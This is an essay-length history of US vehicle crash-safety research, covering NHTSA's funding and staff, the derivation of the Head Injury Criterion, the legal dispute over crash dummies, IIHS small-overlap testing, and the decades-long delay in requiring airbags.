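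Federal money also paid for a test of driver education, which for decades had been the industry's preferred answer to road deaths. In 1976 NHTSA began a large trial in the high schools of DeKalb County, Georgia. Some students took an extensive driving course, some took a basic one, and a control group took none. Haddon had wanted this kind of comparison for safety campaigns. The final report, in 1983, found no statistically significant difference in crashes or traffic violations between the trained students and the control group. Studies paid for by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that offering driver education led teenagers to get their licenses earlier and so to spend more time at risk.

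The third brake light, mounted high in the rear window, was probably the best bargain, although it prevents crashes rather than protecting people in them. Government-funded research on it took about 20 years and cost less than $5 million. The light cut rear-end collisions by more than half in a trial with Washington taxis, and by 44 to 58 percent in a New York trial. After NHTSA required it on all new cars from 1985, the reduction was only 17 percent. Drivers may notice an unfamiliar light more than one that every car has, so a trial on a few hundred taxis could exaggerate the benefit. NHTSA estimated that, even at 17 percent, the light would eventually prevent $910 million a year in property damage and cost car buyers $100 million a year.

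### The crash databases

Setting safety standards required evidence from real crashes as well as from tests. At first, the only real-world crash data were Cornell's records of injury crashes and the National Safety Council's accident figures.

NHTSA spent heavily to replace this patchwork, but the results were poor at first. In 1975 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, judged the agency's crash data inadequate, though the agency had spent $15.8 million in three years on gathering and analyzing it.

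The agency eventually built two main systems. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) records fatal crashes. The National Automotive Sampling System (NASS) investigated a sample of crashes, including ones that people survived. The sample matters because a database of deaths alone leaves out every crash in which a better design saved everyone, which is a worse version of the flaw in Cornell's database.

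NHTSA now uses a newer sample, the Crash Investigation Sampling System. It also uses the Crash Injury Research and Engineering Network, in which trauma doctors and engineers study individual serious crashes together. The network does the kind of work Cornell did with photographs and doctors' reports, but in much more detail.

Researchers can also use large databases to answer questions that laboratory tests can't. NHTSA's *Biomechanics*, an overview of the agency's current research, reports that in comparable crashes women in vehicles from the 1960 to 2009 model years were about 18 percent more likely to die than men. For the 2010 to 2020 models, the gap was about 6 percent, with a margin of error of more than 5 points. The gap has clearly shrunk, but the data on newer cars are still too imprecise to show how much of it remains.

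### The carmakers' own laboratories

In July 1965 GM's chairman could not tell Kennedy what the company spent on safety research. Such spending was still not public in 1990. When the Transportation Research Board's committee added up the country's spending on highway safety research for 1989, it had to leave the car industry's line blank because the figures were proprietary.

The committee could only estimate what the carmakers spent. It thought that the three largest American carmakers together probably spent more on crashworthiness and biomechanics than NHTSA, which spent about $8 million a year. Their total could have been several times that. GM's program was the largest, and its scientists published in peer-reviewed journals, so other researchers could use at least some of their findings. But the committee judged that most private research went into product development, such as stronger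 structures and better restraints. The insurers' institute had a budget of about $8 million and concentrated on analyzing real crashes.

Carmakers did much more crash research after 1966 than before. GM's early experiments on head impacts, for example, led to the forerunner of the measure that NHTSA uses in its crash tests. The law explains part of the increase, because a company that must pass a test has reason to study what the test measures. But regulation can't explain all of it, because the steering column project began in the late 1950s, when no federal standard was expected.

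### The cuts after 1981

Federal funding for highway safety research, adjusted for inflation, averaged about $55 million a year between 1975 and 1981 and about $35 million a year after that. The Transportation Research Board calls this a cut of nearly 40 percent. It attributes at least the fall in driver and pedestrian research to the arrival of the Reagan administration.

The averages understate the loss to research because they include the crash databases, the only category that grew. Spending on vehicle research fell by more than half in real terms. NHTSA's spending on driver licensing, driver education, motorcycles and pedestrians fell from a little over $1.4 million in 1981 to nothing in 1982. Spending on research into getting people to wear seat belts doubled. The agencies concentrated on short projects that supported rules they were already writing, and long-term work suffered most.

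The supply of researchers also shrank. Many scientists trained in highway safety left the field because they could not get support, and few replaced them. The committee wanted an extra $30 to $40 million a year and said it would have asked for more if there had been enough qualified people to spend it. Congress can restore a budget in a year, but training someone to run and interpret cadaver tests takes much longer.

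In 1988 NHTSA proposed a side-impact standard that might cost as much as $100 a car, or more than $1 billion a year. GM's scientists argued that the agency's dummy and injury measure poorly predicted damage to soft organs, and proposed an alternative. The committee thought the federal government had spent too little on biomechanics to settle which side was right. NHTSA was spending about $2 million a year on the subject, roughly 0.2 percent of what the rule might cost car buyers annually.

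Other experts had reached similar conclusions. A review in *Injury in America*, the 1985 report by the National Research Council's Committee on Trauma Research, described knowledge of human tolerance as sparse. NHTSA tied its research to its rules and had struggled to interest medical researchers in car injuries. In 1985 it began a three-year pilot program with the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. NHTSA provided most of the $26 million, and the CDC ran the review of applications. The program set up five research centers, including one at Wayne State that specialized in biomechanics. A little over half of the individual grants went to work on car crash injuries, but few of those projects dealt with the vehicle. Congress made the program permanent in 1989 with money mostly from the health department, which freed NHTSA's share for other research but ended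 the direct link between the two agencies.

The committee complained most strongly that the country spent too little on highway safety research relative to the harm crashes did. Federal and state governments together spent nearly $70 million on it in 1989, about a tenth of 1 percent of what crashes cost the country. For each year of working life lost, the nation spent about 8 times as much on heart disease research and nearly 17 times as much on cancer research. Blumenthal had made a similar comparison for 1965, when he put total spending on traffic accident prevention research at $16.5 million. Prices roughly quadrupled between 1965 and 1989, so the two totals are worth about the same. His total included private money and the 1989 one did not, but the comparison suggests that most of the growth that followed the 1966 laws had been lost by 1989.

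The committee's case calls for some caution because NHTSA and the Federal Highway Administration, which paid for the study, both stood to gain from its advice. The 15 members also included a GM employee and a representative of the insurers' institute. Spending in proportion to deaths is a poor rule by itself, because it ignores how much the next dollar of research would find. The brake light suggests the return could be very high, but the committee naturally chose a success as its example. The argument about side impacts seems stronger, since the government was about to impose a billion-dollar rule without the studies needed to check it.

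### Money and staff in 2026

On paper NHTSA's research funding recently reached a high level. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* gives these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Source and type of research | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget, vehicle safety | 37.9 | 36.6 |
| Regular budget, driver behavior and other highway safety | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| 2021 infrastructure law, vehicle safety | 65.9 | 70.0 |
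| 2021 infrastructure law, highway safety | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Total | 123.0 | 131.2 |

Almost two-thirds of the 2026 total came from the infrastructure law, whose funding ran out when the fiscal year ended on September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Transportation FY2027 Funding Request* (2026) reported in May that nobody in Congress had yet introduced a replacement. The administration did not propose a figure for research in 2027 and said the amount would depend on the new law.

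The totals also count money NHTSA was allowed to spend, whether or not it has spent it. The infrastructure law gave NHTSA $109.7 million in 2025 for a budget line that covers vehicle safety and behavioral research. NHTSA paid out $15 million from that line during the year and expected to pay out $48 million in 2026. Some delay is normal because the agency pays contractors as they do the work. Congress also moved $129 million of NHTSA's infrastructure money for 2026 into the agency's general operations, so the research figures for that year may overstate what is left for research.

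The regular budget gives a better idea of what NHTSA can count on. In 1989 the agency had $40.8 million for research, including its databases and related salaries. Prices are now a little over two and a half times as high, so that was roughly $105 million in today's money. In 2026 the regular budget had $46 million for research and about $61 million for the center that runs the databases, or $107 million altogether. The accounts may not match exactly, but after inflation NHTSA's regular funding for research and data seems to be about what it was when the 1990 committee called the national effort inadequate.

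Both parties have been responsible for the funding shortfalls. In 2023, under President Biden, the administration asked for $317.6 million for NHTSA's vehicle safety programs as a whole, and Congress provided $210 million. In 2026, under President Trump, the administration asked for $223 million and got $200 million.

Staff numbers fell much faster than budgets. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (July 2025) reported on the agency's losses from the administration's program of early departures. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees. NHTSA's budget documents show the equivalent of 782 full-time staff in 2025 and 590 in 2026, down from 646 in 2022. The Congressional Research Service puts the 2025 figure at 762. NHTSA has requested 544 for 2027, but that further drop comes entirely from moving some administrative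 staff into the department's central office.

It is unclear how many of those who left were researchers. NHTSA was already behind before they left. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), Congress ordered 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 the agency had finished six, all late. NHTSA has blamed delays partly on a shortage of money and staff. With fewer staff, the agency is unlikely to catch up, and it will probably also find it harder to write research contracts and use the results.

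Much of the research now concerns software. NHTSA still studies crash injuries, particularly how they differ by sex, size and age, but its plans for 2027 also cover hacking, driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a $5 million, three-year project that the agency announced on July 30, 2026. NHTSA will work with an affiliate of SAE, the engineers' society whose recommended practices were the source of many of the 1967 rules, to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA also exempted Zoox, a robotaxi company, from parts of eight existing standards, including the one on protecting occupants in a crash. If state regulators agree, Zoox can carry paying passengers before the project has produced its data.

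## How injury was turned into a number that a test could use

A car passes or fails a federal crash standard based on instrument readings. To write such a standard, regulators needed a stand-in for the human body, something to measure on it, and a limit for that measurement. The limit for the head goes back to experiments at Wayne State in which Gurdjian and Lissner broke skulls.

### The Wayne State curve

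By dropping steel balls, the two men had learned how much energy it takes to break a skull. They also wanted to know how hard a blow injures a living brain, but they couldn't observe a concussion in a cadaver, so Gurdjian turned to hospital cases. About 80 percent of concussion cases also had a linear skull fracture, which is a simple crack, according to *Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint*, a NHTSA technical report by Eppinger, Sun and colleagues (1999). In 1955 Gurdjian's group concluded that the load that cracks a skull is a fair guide to the load that injures the brain.

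The inference has a gap because a limit that only prevents skull fractures would not protect people who get a concussion without one. If 80 percent of concussion patients have a cracked skull, the other 20 percent are in this group. Hospitals also see the worse cases, so the share of all concussions without a fracture was probably higher than 20 percent.

In 1960 Lissner and his colleagues published what became the Wayne State Tolerance Curve. For blows from front to back, it plots the average acceleration of the head, in g, against how long the blow lasts, in milliseconds. The curve starts high and falls because the brain tolerates a much harder blow if it is brief. Any blow above the curve counts as dangerous.

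The finished curve combined three kinds of evidence (King, 2000, *Fundamentals of Impact Biomechanics*). Skull fractures in cadavers covered the shortest blows and showed the load at which bone breaks. Concussion experiments on animals covered longer blows and showed the load at which an animal's brain stops working properly. Volunteers on sleds like Stapp's covered the longest, but they were not injured, so their runs showed only that the true limit was somewhere higher. The curve was therefore likely to be too strict for long, gentle decelerations, and this later caused trouble.

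King, who worked at Wayne State himself, writes that the curve was based on very few data points and questionable instruments. But he thinks it turned out to be roughly right, because a Japanese group confirmed it in 1980 with experiments on monkeys and other primates.

### From a curve to a formula

A curve of this kind is hard to use in a rule, because the head's acceleration changes throughout a real crash and there is no single value to look up. Charles Gadd, an engineer at General Motors, wanted to reduce the whole blow to one number.

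He noticed that the curve becomes nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A straight line on such a plot means that one quantity varies as a power of the other, and here the fit was

*a*²·⁵ × *T* = constant

where *a* is the acceleration and *T* the duration. King describes this as a line with a slope of −2.5, which is correct if duration is on the vertical axis. With acceleration on the vertical axis, as the Wayne State group drew it, the slope is −1/2.5, or −0.4. Either way, halving the duration of a blow raises the acceleration the head can stand by only about a third.

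The exponent 2.5 thus came from the shape of the curve, not from a theory of how brains are injured. An exponent above 1 does make some sense, because it makes a hard, short stop count for more. With an exponent of 1, the formula would give acceleration times time, which is the change in speed, so a head that stopped from 30 mph in a tenth of a second would score the same as one that stopped in a hundredth.

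Gadd added up the contributions of every instant of the blow to get his Severity Index:

Severity Index = ∫ *a*²·⁵ d*t*

with *a* in g and *t* in seconds. He chose 1,000 as the limit because it matched some of the Wayne State data.

Suppose a head moving at about 22 mph slows at a constant 100 g and stops in 10 milliseconds, over about 5 centimeters. Raising 100 to the power 2.5 gives 100,000, and multiplying by 0.01 seconds gives 1,000, which is the limit. If the head instead takes 20 milliseconds to stop, over about 10 centimeters, the deceleration is 50 g. Raising 50 to the power 2.5 gives about 17,700, and multiplying by 0.02 seconds gives about 354. Doubling the depth of the padding halves the deceleration and cuts the index by almost two-thirds.

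For any steady stop, the index is proportional to the fourth power of the speed divided by the stopping distance to the power 1.5. A head that hits the same panel 10 percent faster scores 46 percent higher. An unbelted passenger whose head hits a hard dashboard at 30 mph and stops within 5 centimeters scores about 3,400, while someone who slows with the car from the same speed over 0.6 meters scores about 80.

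In 1971 John Versace, an engineer at Ford, proposed a revision. The Wayne State curve uses the average acceleration of a blow, but Gadd's index raises each instant's acceleration to the power 2.5 before adding them up, which overstates an uneven blow relative to the curve. Versace averaged first. His version became the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which engineers have used ever since:

HIC = the largest value of *A*²·⁵ × (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

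Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ are any two moments during the blow and *A* is the average acceleration between them. A computer calculates the result for every stretch of the record from the sensors in the dummy's head and keeps the highest. For a blow of constant force, HIC and the Severity Index are equal, so the worked examples above hold for both. The government proposed using HIC in its frontal crash standard in March 1972 and adopted it later that year, with the limit still at 1,000.

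### How long a blow should count

The original HIC did not cap the length of the stretch of time it covered, so a long and fairly gentle deceleration could produce a high score. For example, Stapp averaged about 21 g for 1.4 seconds in his last sled run. If his head slowed as the sled did, his HIC was at least 2,700, nearly three times the limit, yet he had no permanent injury.

NHTSA accepted that volunteers rarely came to harm in long events, and in October 1986 it moved to limit the window to 36 milliseconds. Under that limit, Stapp's ride could not have scored much above 520, even if the peak had lasted the whole time. Some had asked for 15 or 17 milliseconds. NHTSA tried 17 on the crash tests it had and found that the share of failures fell from 46 to 35 percent. It refused the shorter window mainly because it did not want to make the standard easier to pass. That was cautious, but it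 meant the agency set the window partly by how many cars would fail, not by any finding about brain injury.

In the late 1990s, NHTSA was rewriting the standard for airbags, and the carmakers' trade association proposed 15 milliseconds again, this time with the limit lowered from 1,000 to 700. Canada already used those figures. The association pointed out that in the original cadaver data no specimen had a fracture or brain damage with a HIC duration above 13 milliseconds. Volunteers restrained by airbags had also scored above 1,000 on the 36-millisecond version without brain injury or a broken skull. Eppinger and colleagues compared the two versions on 295 of the government's 35-mph crash tests:

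| | Passed 36 ms / 1,000 | Failed 36 ms / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed 15 ms / 700** | 260 | 7 |
| **Failed 15 ms / 700** | 10 | 18 |

The two versions agreed on 278 of the 295 tests. NHTSA proposed the change in 1999, describing it as equally strict for long blows and stricter for short ones, and adopted it in 2000. That description slightly overstates the new rule's strictness. For long blows with steady deceleration, the old rule allowed up to about 60 g and the new one allows up to about 74 g. The new rule is stricter only for steady blows shorter than about 21 milliseconds, which include most impacts against something hard.

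### What a score of 700 means

A HIC score has no physical meaning of its own, so researchers had to find out how often people with a given score are hurt. The main evidence comes from 54 impacts to cadaver heads, in free falls onto rigid or padded surfaces, on sleds against windshields, or in helmets. The lowest score with a skull fracture was 450, and the highest without one was 2,351.

With so much overlap, the best anyone can do is fit a probability. The fitted curve gives the chance of a skull fracture as

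*P* = *N*[(ln HIC − 6.96) / 0.847]

where *N* is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a distance from the average on a bell curve into a probability. At a score of 700 the chance is 31 percent. At the old limit of 1,000 it is 47 percent. So for more than a quarter of a century a car could legally pass with a score at which nearly half the cadaver skulls would be expected to crack.

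This is less alarming than it sounds. King explains that engineers deliberately set the tolerance level at a moderate to severe injury because a car that prevented every injury would cost too much, and the fractures in the curve start at moderate severity. Most cars also score far below the limit. In 40 government compliance tests on 1996 to 1999 models, drivers averaged 222, for which the curve gives a risk of about 3 percent. But such a wide margin means the limit does little to separate good cars from mediocre ones.

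HIC's link to brain injury is less well established than its link to fracture. In 1985 researchers fitted a curve for brain injury that was almost identical to the fracture curve, but Eppinger and colleagues say the methods had several limitations. They call the relationship between HIC and brain injury "somewhat uncertain" and give that as a reason for making the limit stricter.

The larger problem is that HIC uses only straight-line acceleration. When the head rotates suddenly, the brain lags behind the skull. This can tear the veins that connect them or stretch the nerve fibers inside the brain, which doctors call diffuse axonal injury. Two blows with the same HIC can turn the head by very different amounts. According to King, most head impacts involve both kinds of motion, yet in 2000 nobody had a validated criterion for rotation. He thought finding a better measure would take more animal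 experiments, which ethical objections limit. He also complained that many safety standards were no longer scientifically sound, because knowledge had advanced and standards are hard to change once in force.

### Children, necks and chests

The lack of evidence was most obvious for children. Few drop tests have been done with the heads of dead children, so engineers scale the adult limit instead. The result depends heavily on what they scale by. Eppinger and colleagues give three limits for a one-year-old, on the old scale where the adult limit was 1,000. If only the size of the head matters, the child's limit is 1,344. If the softness of infant bone matters too, it is 138, about a tenth as high. If the joints between the skull bones control how the head deforms, and those joints are weaker in young children as tendons are, it is 659.

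NHTSA set the children's limits on the new 700-point scale with the manufacturers' method, which relies on how the strength of brain tissue changes with age. No data on that existed, so the manufacturers assumed that it changes as the strength of the heel tendon does. The resulting limits were 570 for a three-year-old and 390 for a one-year-old. The agency's own computer models of children's heads had suggested limits of 300 to 400 and 200 to 300, respectively. NHTSA called the two methods approximately equivalent, but each limit it chose was well above the top of the models' range.

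The limits for the neck were based on even less evidence. In the 1990s, one federal test limited how far a crash may bend the neck backward, using a figure scaled up from a single small cadaver with ligament damage. For bending forward, no test subject was hurt, so the highest load measured became the limit. The compression limit came from the force recorded when researchers hit a dummy with a football tackling block of the kind that had reportedly caused serious injuries to players. All these limits were meant to be conservative, but they give little indication of where injury begins.

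The evidence on chests was better. NHTSA had 71 frontal tests on cadavers with various combinations of belts and airbags, and a formula combining the chest's acceleration and compression predicted injuries better than either measure alone. Carmakers questioned some of the data and argued that a limit based on the formula would push them toward more aggressive airbags or softer car structures. The agency conceded that questions remained, and it kept separate limits on acceleration and compression in the rule, using the formula only to estimate the rule's benefits.

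### The dummy goes to court

All these limits apply to readings from a dummy, so the dummy has to respond like a human body. Sierra Engineering built the first American crash dummy, Sierra Sam, in 1949 for air force tests of ejection seats. By the 1960s carmakers were buying dummies from Sierra and a rival, Alderson Research Laboratories.

Those dummies were crude. *Comparison of Head Acceleration Injury Indices in Cadaver Skull Fracture* (Hodgson and Thomas, 1971) describes dropping forty cadavers headfirst onto surfaces of different shapes until the skulls broke. An Alderson dummy dropped on its forehead onto a flat plate from similar heights scored higher than the cadavers. An inspector who used that dummy with a limit based on cadavers would therefore fail cars too readily.

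By then NHTSA was writing such a limit into law. Standard 208 had begun in 1967 as a rule about seat belts. In 1971 the agency rewrote it to require passive restraints, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. In practice this meant airbags. Every new car was to have complete passive protection by August 1975, and manufacturers would prove it by crashing the car into a barrier at 30 mph with dummies inside. Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and a group of importers sued.

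The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* in December 1972. The companies lost most of their arguments. The court held that the government may require technology that doesn't exist yet, and that the government had enough evidence to prefer passive restraints to belts. But the 1966 Act says that standards must be "stated in objective terms", and the companies won on this point because the standard didn't define the test dummy objectively enough.

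The court defined an objective test as one that gives identical results under identical conditions and relies on instruments rather than opinion. The rule required manufacturers to use a dummy that met a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers, and the court found three faults in that specification. It allowed a neck of any stiffness, though stiffness affects the forces on the head. It allowed chests to vary so much that two dummies could both comply and record very different decelerations. It also did not precisely specify the construction of the head, which affects the reading of the sensor inside. A manufacturer could therefore pass its own test, then fail the government's and face large penalties because the two had used different dummies.

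Few people disputed that the dummy specification had shortcomings. The engineers' own subcommittee had written in May 1971 that it was meant for a research tool and was a guide at most. A federal laboratory that later became part of NHTSA had found it inadequate, and so had the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. GM, which did not join the lawsuit, had sent NHTSA a list of changes it thought necessary. NHTSA claimed only that the dummy was the "best available". It offered not to penalize a company if the agency concluded that differences between dummies had caused a failure. The court called this promise illusory because NHTSA itself would decide the cause.

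A consumer group, the Center for Auto Safety, argued that the test equipment was too minor a part of the rule to justify striking it down. The court replied that the injury limits and test procedures were the core of the rule. The government sets a level of performance and the manufacturer may meet it in any way it likes, so without a reliable test there is no standard. The court struck out only the paragraph on the dummy, told NHTSA to write better specifications, and ordered it to postpone the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it had done so.

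Judge William Miller dissented from this part. He thought "objective" meant only that a standard must be measurable, and that the 1966 Act treats the standard and the method of checking compliance separately. He also saw no reason why the industry should not help develop the dummy along with the airbag. In his view, the decision would indefinitely postpone a device that promised to save many lives.

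The majority was right that a manufacturer can't design a car to pass a test whose results depend on the choice of dummy. But Miller's worry about delay was reasonable, and the dispute over airbags went on for many more years. The faults in the dummy were quite easy to fix. NHTSA published detailed specifications for a new dummy in August 1973, eight months after the ruling, and could presumably have done so before it issued the rule.

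The companies had also argued that the dummy poorly predicted how people respond. The court said it did not need to decide this, since the dummy had already failed on consistency. The ruling forced the government to make the dummy's readings consistent but did not require it to make the dummy more like a person, and a dummy can give the same reading every time and still be unlike one.

### Hybrid III

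GM did much of the work on both problems. In 1971 it combined the best parts of the Sierra and Alderson dummies into Hybrid I. Hybrid II, with better shoulders, spine and knees, followed in 1972, and NHTSA adopted it in 1973. It gave consistent readings, but its neck and chest were still not much like a person's.

NHTSA then paid GM to build a more humanlike dummy. That contract led to Hybrid III, which GM introduced in 1976. Its head is an aluminum shell under a vinyl skin. The shell doesn't flex as a real skull does, so GM chose the stiffness of the skin to make the head decelerate like the heads of cadavers dropped on hard surfaces. The neck bends and the ribs compress in ways that match data from volunteers and cadavers, much of it from Wayne State.

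NHTSA did not let manufacturers test with the better dummy, Hybrid III, until 1986, after GM had petitioned for it, and did not require it until 1997, when the design was 21 years old. Hybrid III is still the standard dummy in American frontal crash tests. It represents a man of about 5 feet 9 inches and 172 pounds, but the average American man now weighs nearly 200 pounds.

### Mostly men

The data behind the dummies came mostly from men. SAE International's *Human Tolerance to Impact Conditions as Related to Motor Vehicle Design* (2011), a reference report for car designers with data up to 1981, states that most of its figures apply to adult males because little information on women or children was available. The head data are a partial exception, since the skulls used to develop HIC came from both sexes.

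When NHTSA added a small female dummy to its frontal standard in 2000, it had to scale the dummy's injury limits from a man's. Scaling by size alone suggested that small women could withstand more chest acceleration than average men and should have a higher head injury limit, 779 instead of 700. Eppinger and colleagues doubted this because women tend to have less dense bones, but they had no data comparing the strength of male and female tissue. They therefore assumed that the effects of size and bone density cancel, and gave small women the same limits as average men for head injury and chest acceleration. They lowered the limit on chest compression from 63 millimeters to 52.

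The female Hybrid III represents a woman of roughly 5 feet and 110 pounds, smaller than about 95 percent of American women. It is useful because small drivers sit close to the airbag. But the government has no dummy of an average woman, and the female Hybrid III's skeleton is largely a scaled-down version of the male one, which leaves out differences in pelvis shape and neck strength.

It is hard to tell how much this matters on the road. The gap between women's and men's risk of death has narrowed in car models from 2010 onward. Those cars all had to pass tests with the small female dummy, which may have helped, but they also had better belts and airbags for everyone.

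NHTSA has been working on a successor to Hybrid III, called THOR (Test Device for Human Occupant Restraint), since before 2000. THOR has a more flexible spine and many more sensors, including several that measure the chest at different points. In 1999 Eppinger and colleagues described its legs as still under development. In September 2023, NHTSA proposed adding the male THOR to its official list of test dummies. In November 2025 the Department of Transportation published the design of a female THOR, which engineers had based on women's bodies from the start. Publication allows companies to build and buy the dummy, but carmakers won't have to pass a test with it unless NHTSA writes a further rule. The agency took 21 years to require Hybrid III.

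### Designing to the test

Carmakers design cars to pass the tests they will face. Standards are meant to have this effect, but it can leave people unprotected in crashes that differ only slightly from the tests. The clearest example involves a test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), whose ratings have no legal force but influence buyers.

For years IIHS crashed cars into a barrier that overlapped a large part of the front. Nearly every car came to earn the top rating, "good", but people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or badly hurt drivers of good-rated cars involved only a narrow strip at the front corner, as when a car clips a tree or a pole. Such a crash can miss the main energy-absorbing beams, which are farther in, and push the wheel back toward the driver's feet.

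In 2012 IIHS added a test for this, in which a quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. IIHS started with the driver's side because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. Carmakers strengthened the structure in response, and ratings improved.

IIHS engineers then ran the test on the passenger's side. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS*, tested seven small SUVs that all had good driver's-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating for the passenger's side. The rest ranged from poor to acceptable, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). The barrier, speed and overlap were the same as in the driver's-side test, so the companies had known how to protect the passenger but mostly had not done it.

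Part of the difference may arise because a car isn't symmetrical under the hood, and IIHS (2017) acknowledged that what works on the left might not work on the right. But two of the SUVs also went through the older, wider test on the passenger's side, and both did as well there as on the driver's. Becky Mueller, who led the study, suggested that this was because many models sell worldwide, and in countries that drive on the left the same wider test hits the right side, where the driver sits. Engineers had protected the right side against the wider crash because it was tested there. Seven models are a small sample, and IIHS chose them because they had done well on the left, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits both results.

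IIHS then added a separate test for the passenger's side. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017), which reprints the institute's announcement, says that some manufacturers had been giving "short shrift" to the right side. Ten midsize cars earned a good rating in the first round of tests. From 2018, a car needed a good or acceptable passenger-side rating to win the institute's highest award.

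Designing to the test also seems to have saved lives among drivers, the people it covered. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that a driver in a car with a good rating on the driver's side is 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in one rated poor. Companies that did well on this test may also have made their cars safer in other ways, so some of the 12 percent may not be due to the structure.

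## The delay over airbags and the count of lives saved

The federal government began requiring energy-absorbing steering columns in 1968, about ten years after GM started work on them. Airbags took almost three times as long. The government first proposed a rule on passive restraints in 1969 but did not require airbags in every new car until the 1998 model year. Engineers knew how to build airbags for most of that time, so a lack of research can't be the main reason for the delay.

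### From the first proposal to the Supreme Court

Few people wore the seat belts that Standard 208 originally required, so officials proposed requiring passive restraints in 1969 and adopted a first version of the rule in 1970. For the two years before the August 1975 deadline, carmakers could instead install belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

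The evidence for airbags then came mostly from crash sleds and barrier tests, because hardly anyone had driven a car that had one. The Sixth Circuit thought the evidence was enough and delayed the requirement only because of problems with the test dummy. By the time NHTSA had fixed the dummy, carmakers were putting interlocks in their 1974 models to make people wear seat belts, and drivers hated them. According to a case outline by the LSU Law Center, Congress in 1974 banned rules requiring interlocks and reserved the right to veto any later rule on passive restraints such as airbags. The reaction against interlocks thus set back airbags too.

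In 1976 William Coleman, President Ford's transportation secretary, suspended the requirement. He accepted that passive restraints were practical, but he expected the public to resist them as it had resisted the interlock, so he proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. GM had by then sold about 10,000 cars with airbags, far too few to show how many lives they saved. The Federal Highway Administration counts about 34 deaths for every 100,000 registered vehicles in 1975, so 10,000 ordinary cars would account for three or four deaths a year. Frontal crashes caused about half of deaths. Kahane (2015), a NHTSA statistician, estimated in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* that airbags cut deaths by about a quarter among belted drivers in head-on crashes with other vehicles. On those figures airbags would prevent roughly one death in eight, and those in GM's cars would have taken more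 than two years to save one person. Coleman's trial could have detected the effect within a few years, since 500,000 cars would account for about 170 deaths a year and airbags would have prevented about 20 of them.

Brock Adams, who took over the department under President Carter a few months later, dropped the trial and restored the requirement, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. He expected it to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes. Congress did not veto the rule, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 1979.

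The Reagan administration withdrew the rule in 1981, before any company had to comply. Adams had assumed that most new cars would get airbags, but the companies planned to put automatic belts in nearly all of them, and owners could unhook these belts and leave them unhooked. NHTSA argued that so many owners would do this that it could no longer be sure the rule was worth its cost of about $1 billion. That was a fair objection to detachable belts, but it didn't apply to airbags, which NHTSA could have required instead.

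Insurers sued, and on June 24, 1983 they won in the U.S. Supreme Court. *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* is still the leading case on what an agency must do to abandon one of its own rules. The lower court had demanded "increasingly clear and convincing reasons" because of Congress's reaction to earlier versions of the standard. The carmakers' trade association argued that withdrawing a rule should get no more scrutiny than never issuing one. The Court rejected both positions and held that an agency must justify withdrawing a rule as it would justify issuing one. NHTSA had not justified its withdrawal, above all because it had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

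*Who we are*, a history by the insurers' institute IIHS, describes the Court's decision as a ruling in favor of insurers' efforts to get airbags into cars. That is a little generous, because the Court ordered NHTSA only to reconsider and give better reasons.

### From the Supreme Court to the 1991 law

Elizabeth Dole, the next transportation secretary, issued a new rule in 1984. As the Justice Department later described it to the Supreme Court, the rule required passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in that began on September 1, 1986. But the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed strict enough laws requiring people to wear seat belts by April 1989.

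Carmakers therefore had a strong reason to lobby for belt laws, and they did. Many states passed belt laws, but too few passed ones that met Dole's conditions, so the requirement stood. Kahane estimates that safety technologies in cars and light trucks saved 4,835 people in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988. Very few cars had airbags yet, and he attributes the increase to the belt laws, which got millions of people to use belts that had been in their cars for years.

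Evidence from real crashes built up slowly because carmakers sold few cars with airbags. The institute ran crash tests that showed airbags working in frontal crashes and presented the highlights to a congressional committee. It also publicized a head-on collision in rural Virginia between two 1989 Chrysler LeBarons, which it believed was the first between two cars with airbags. Both drivers walked away with minor injuries. A single crash is weak evidence, but the cars came from a company that had sued in the early 1970s to stop the passive restraint rule. Congress ended the argument in December 1991 with a highway funding law that required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all cars from the 1998 model year, and in light trucks a year later.

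A lack of evidence does seem to have held back the rule in 1976, when too few cars on the road had airbags to measure their effect. But carmakers had little reason to sell many airbags without a rule, and Coleman wanted more evidence before he would enforce one. Later delays happened because each new administration from Ford's to Reagan's undid the previous one's decision, and because carmakers preferred the cheapest device the rule allowed.

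### What the delay cost

About 35,000 people a year were dying in cars and light trucks around 1980. If airbags prevent one death in eight, they would have saved about 4,400 people a year once every vehicle had them. A delay of 15 to 20 years would then have led to roughly 65,000 to 90,000 more deaths. That estimate is probably too high, because the airbags of the 1970s were cruder and didn't protect anyone in the back seat, but the delay very likely led to tens of thousands of deaths.

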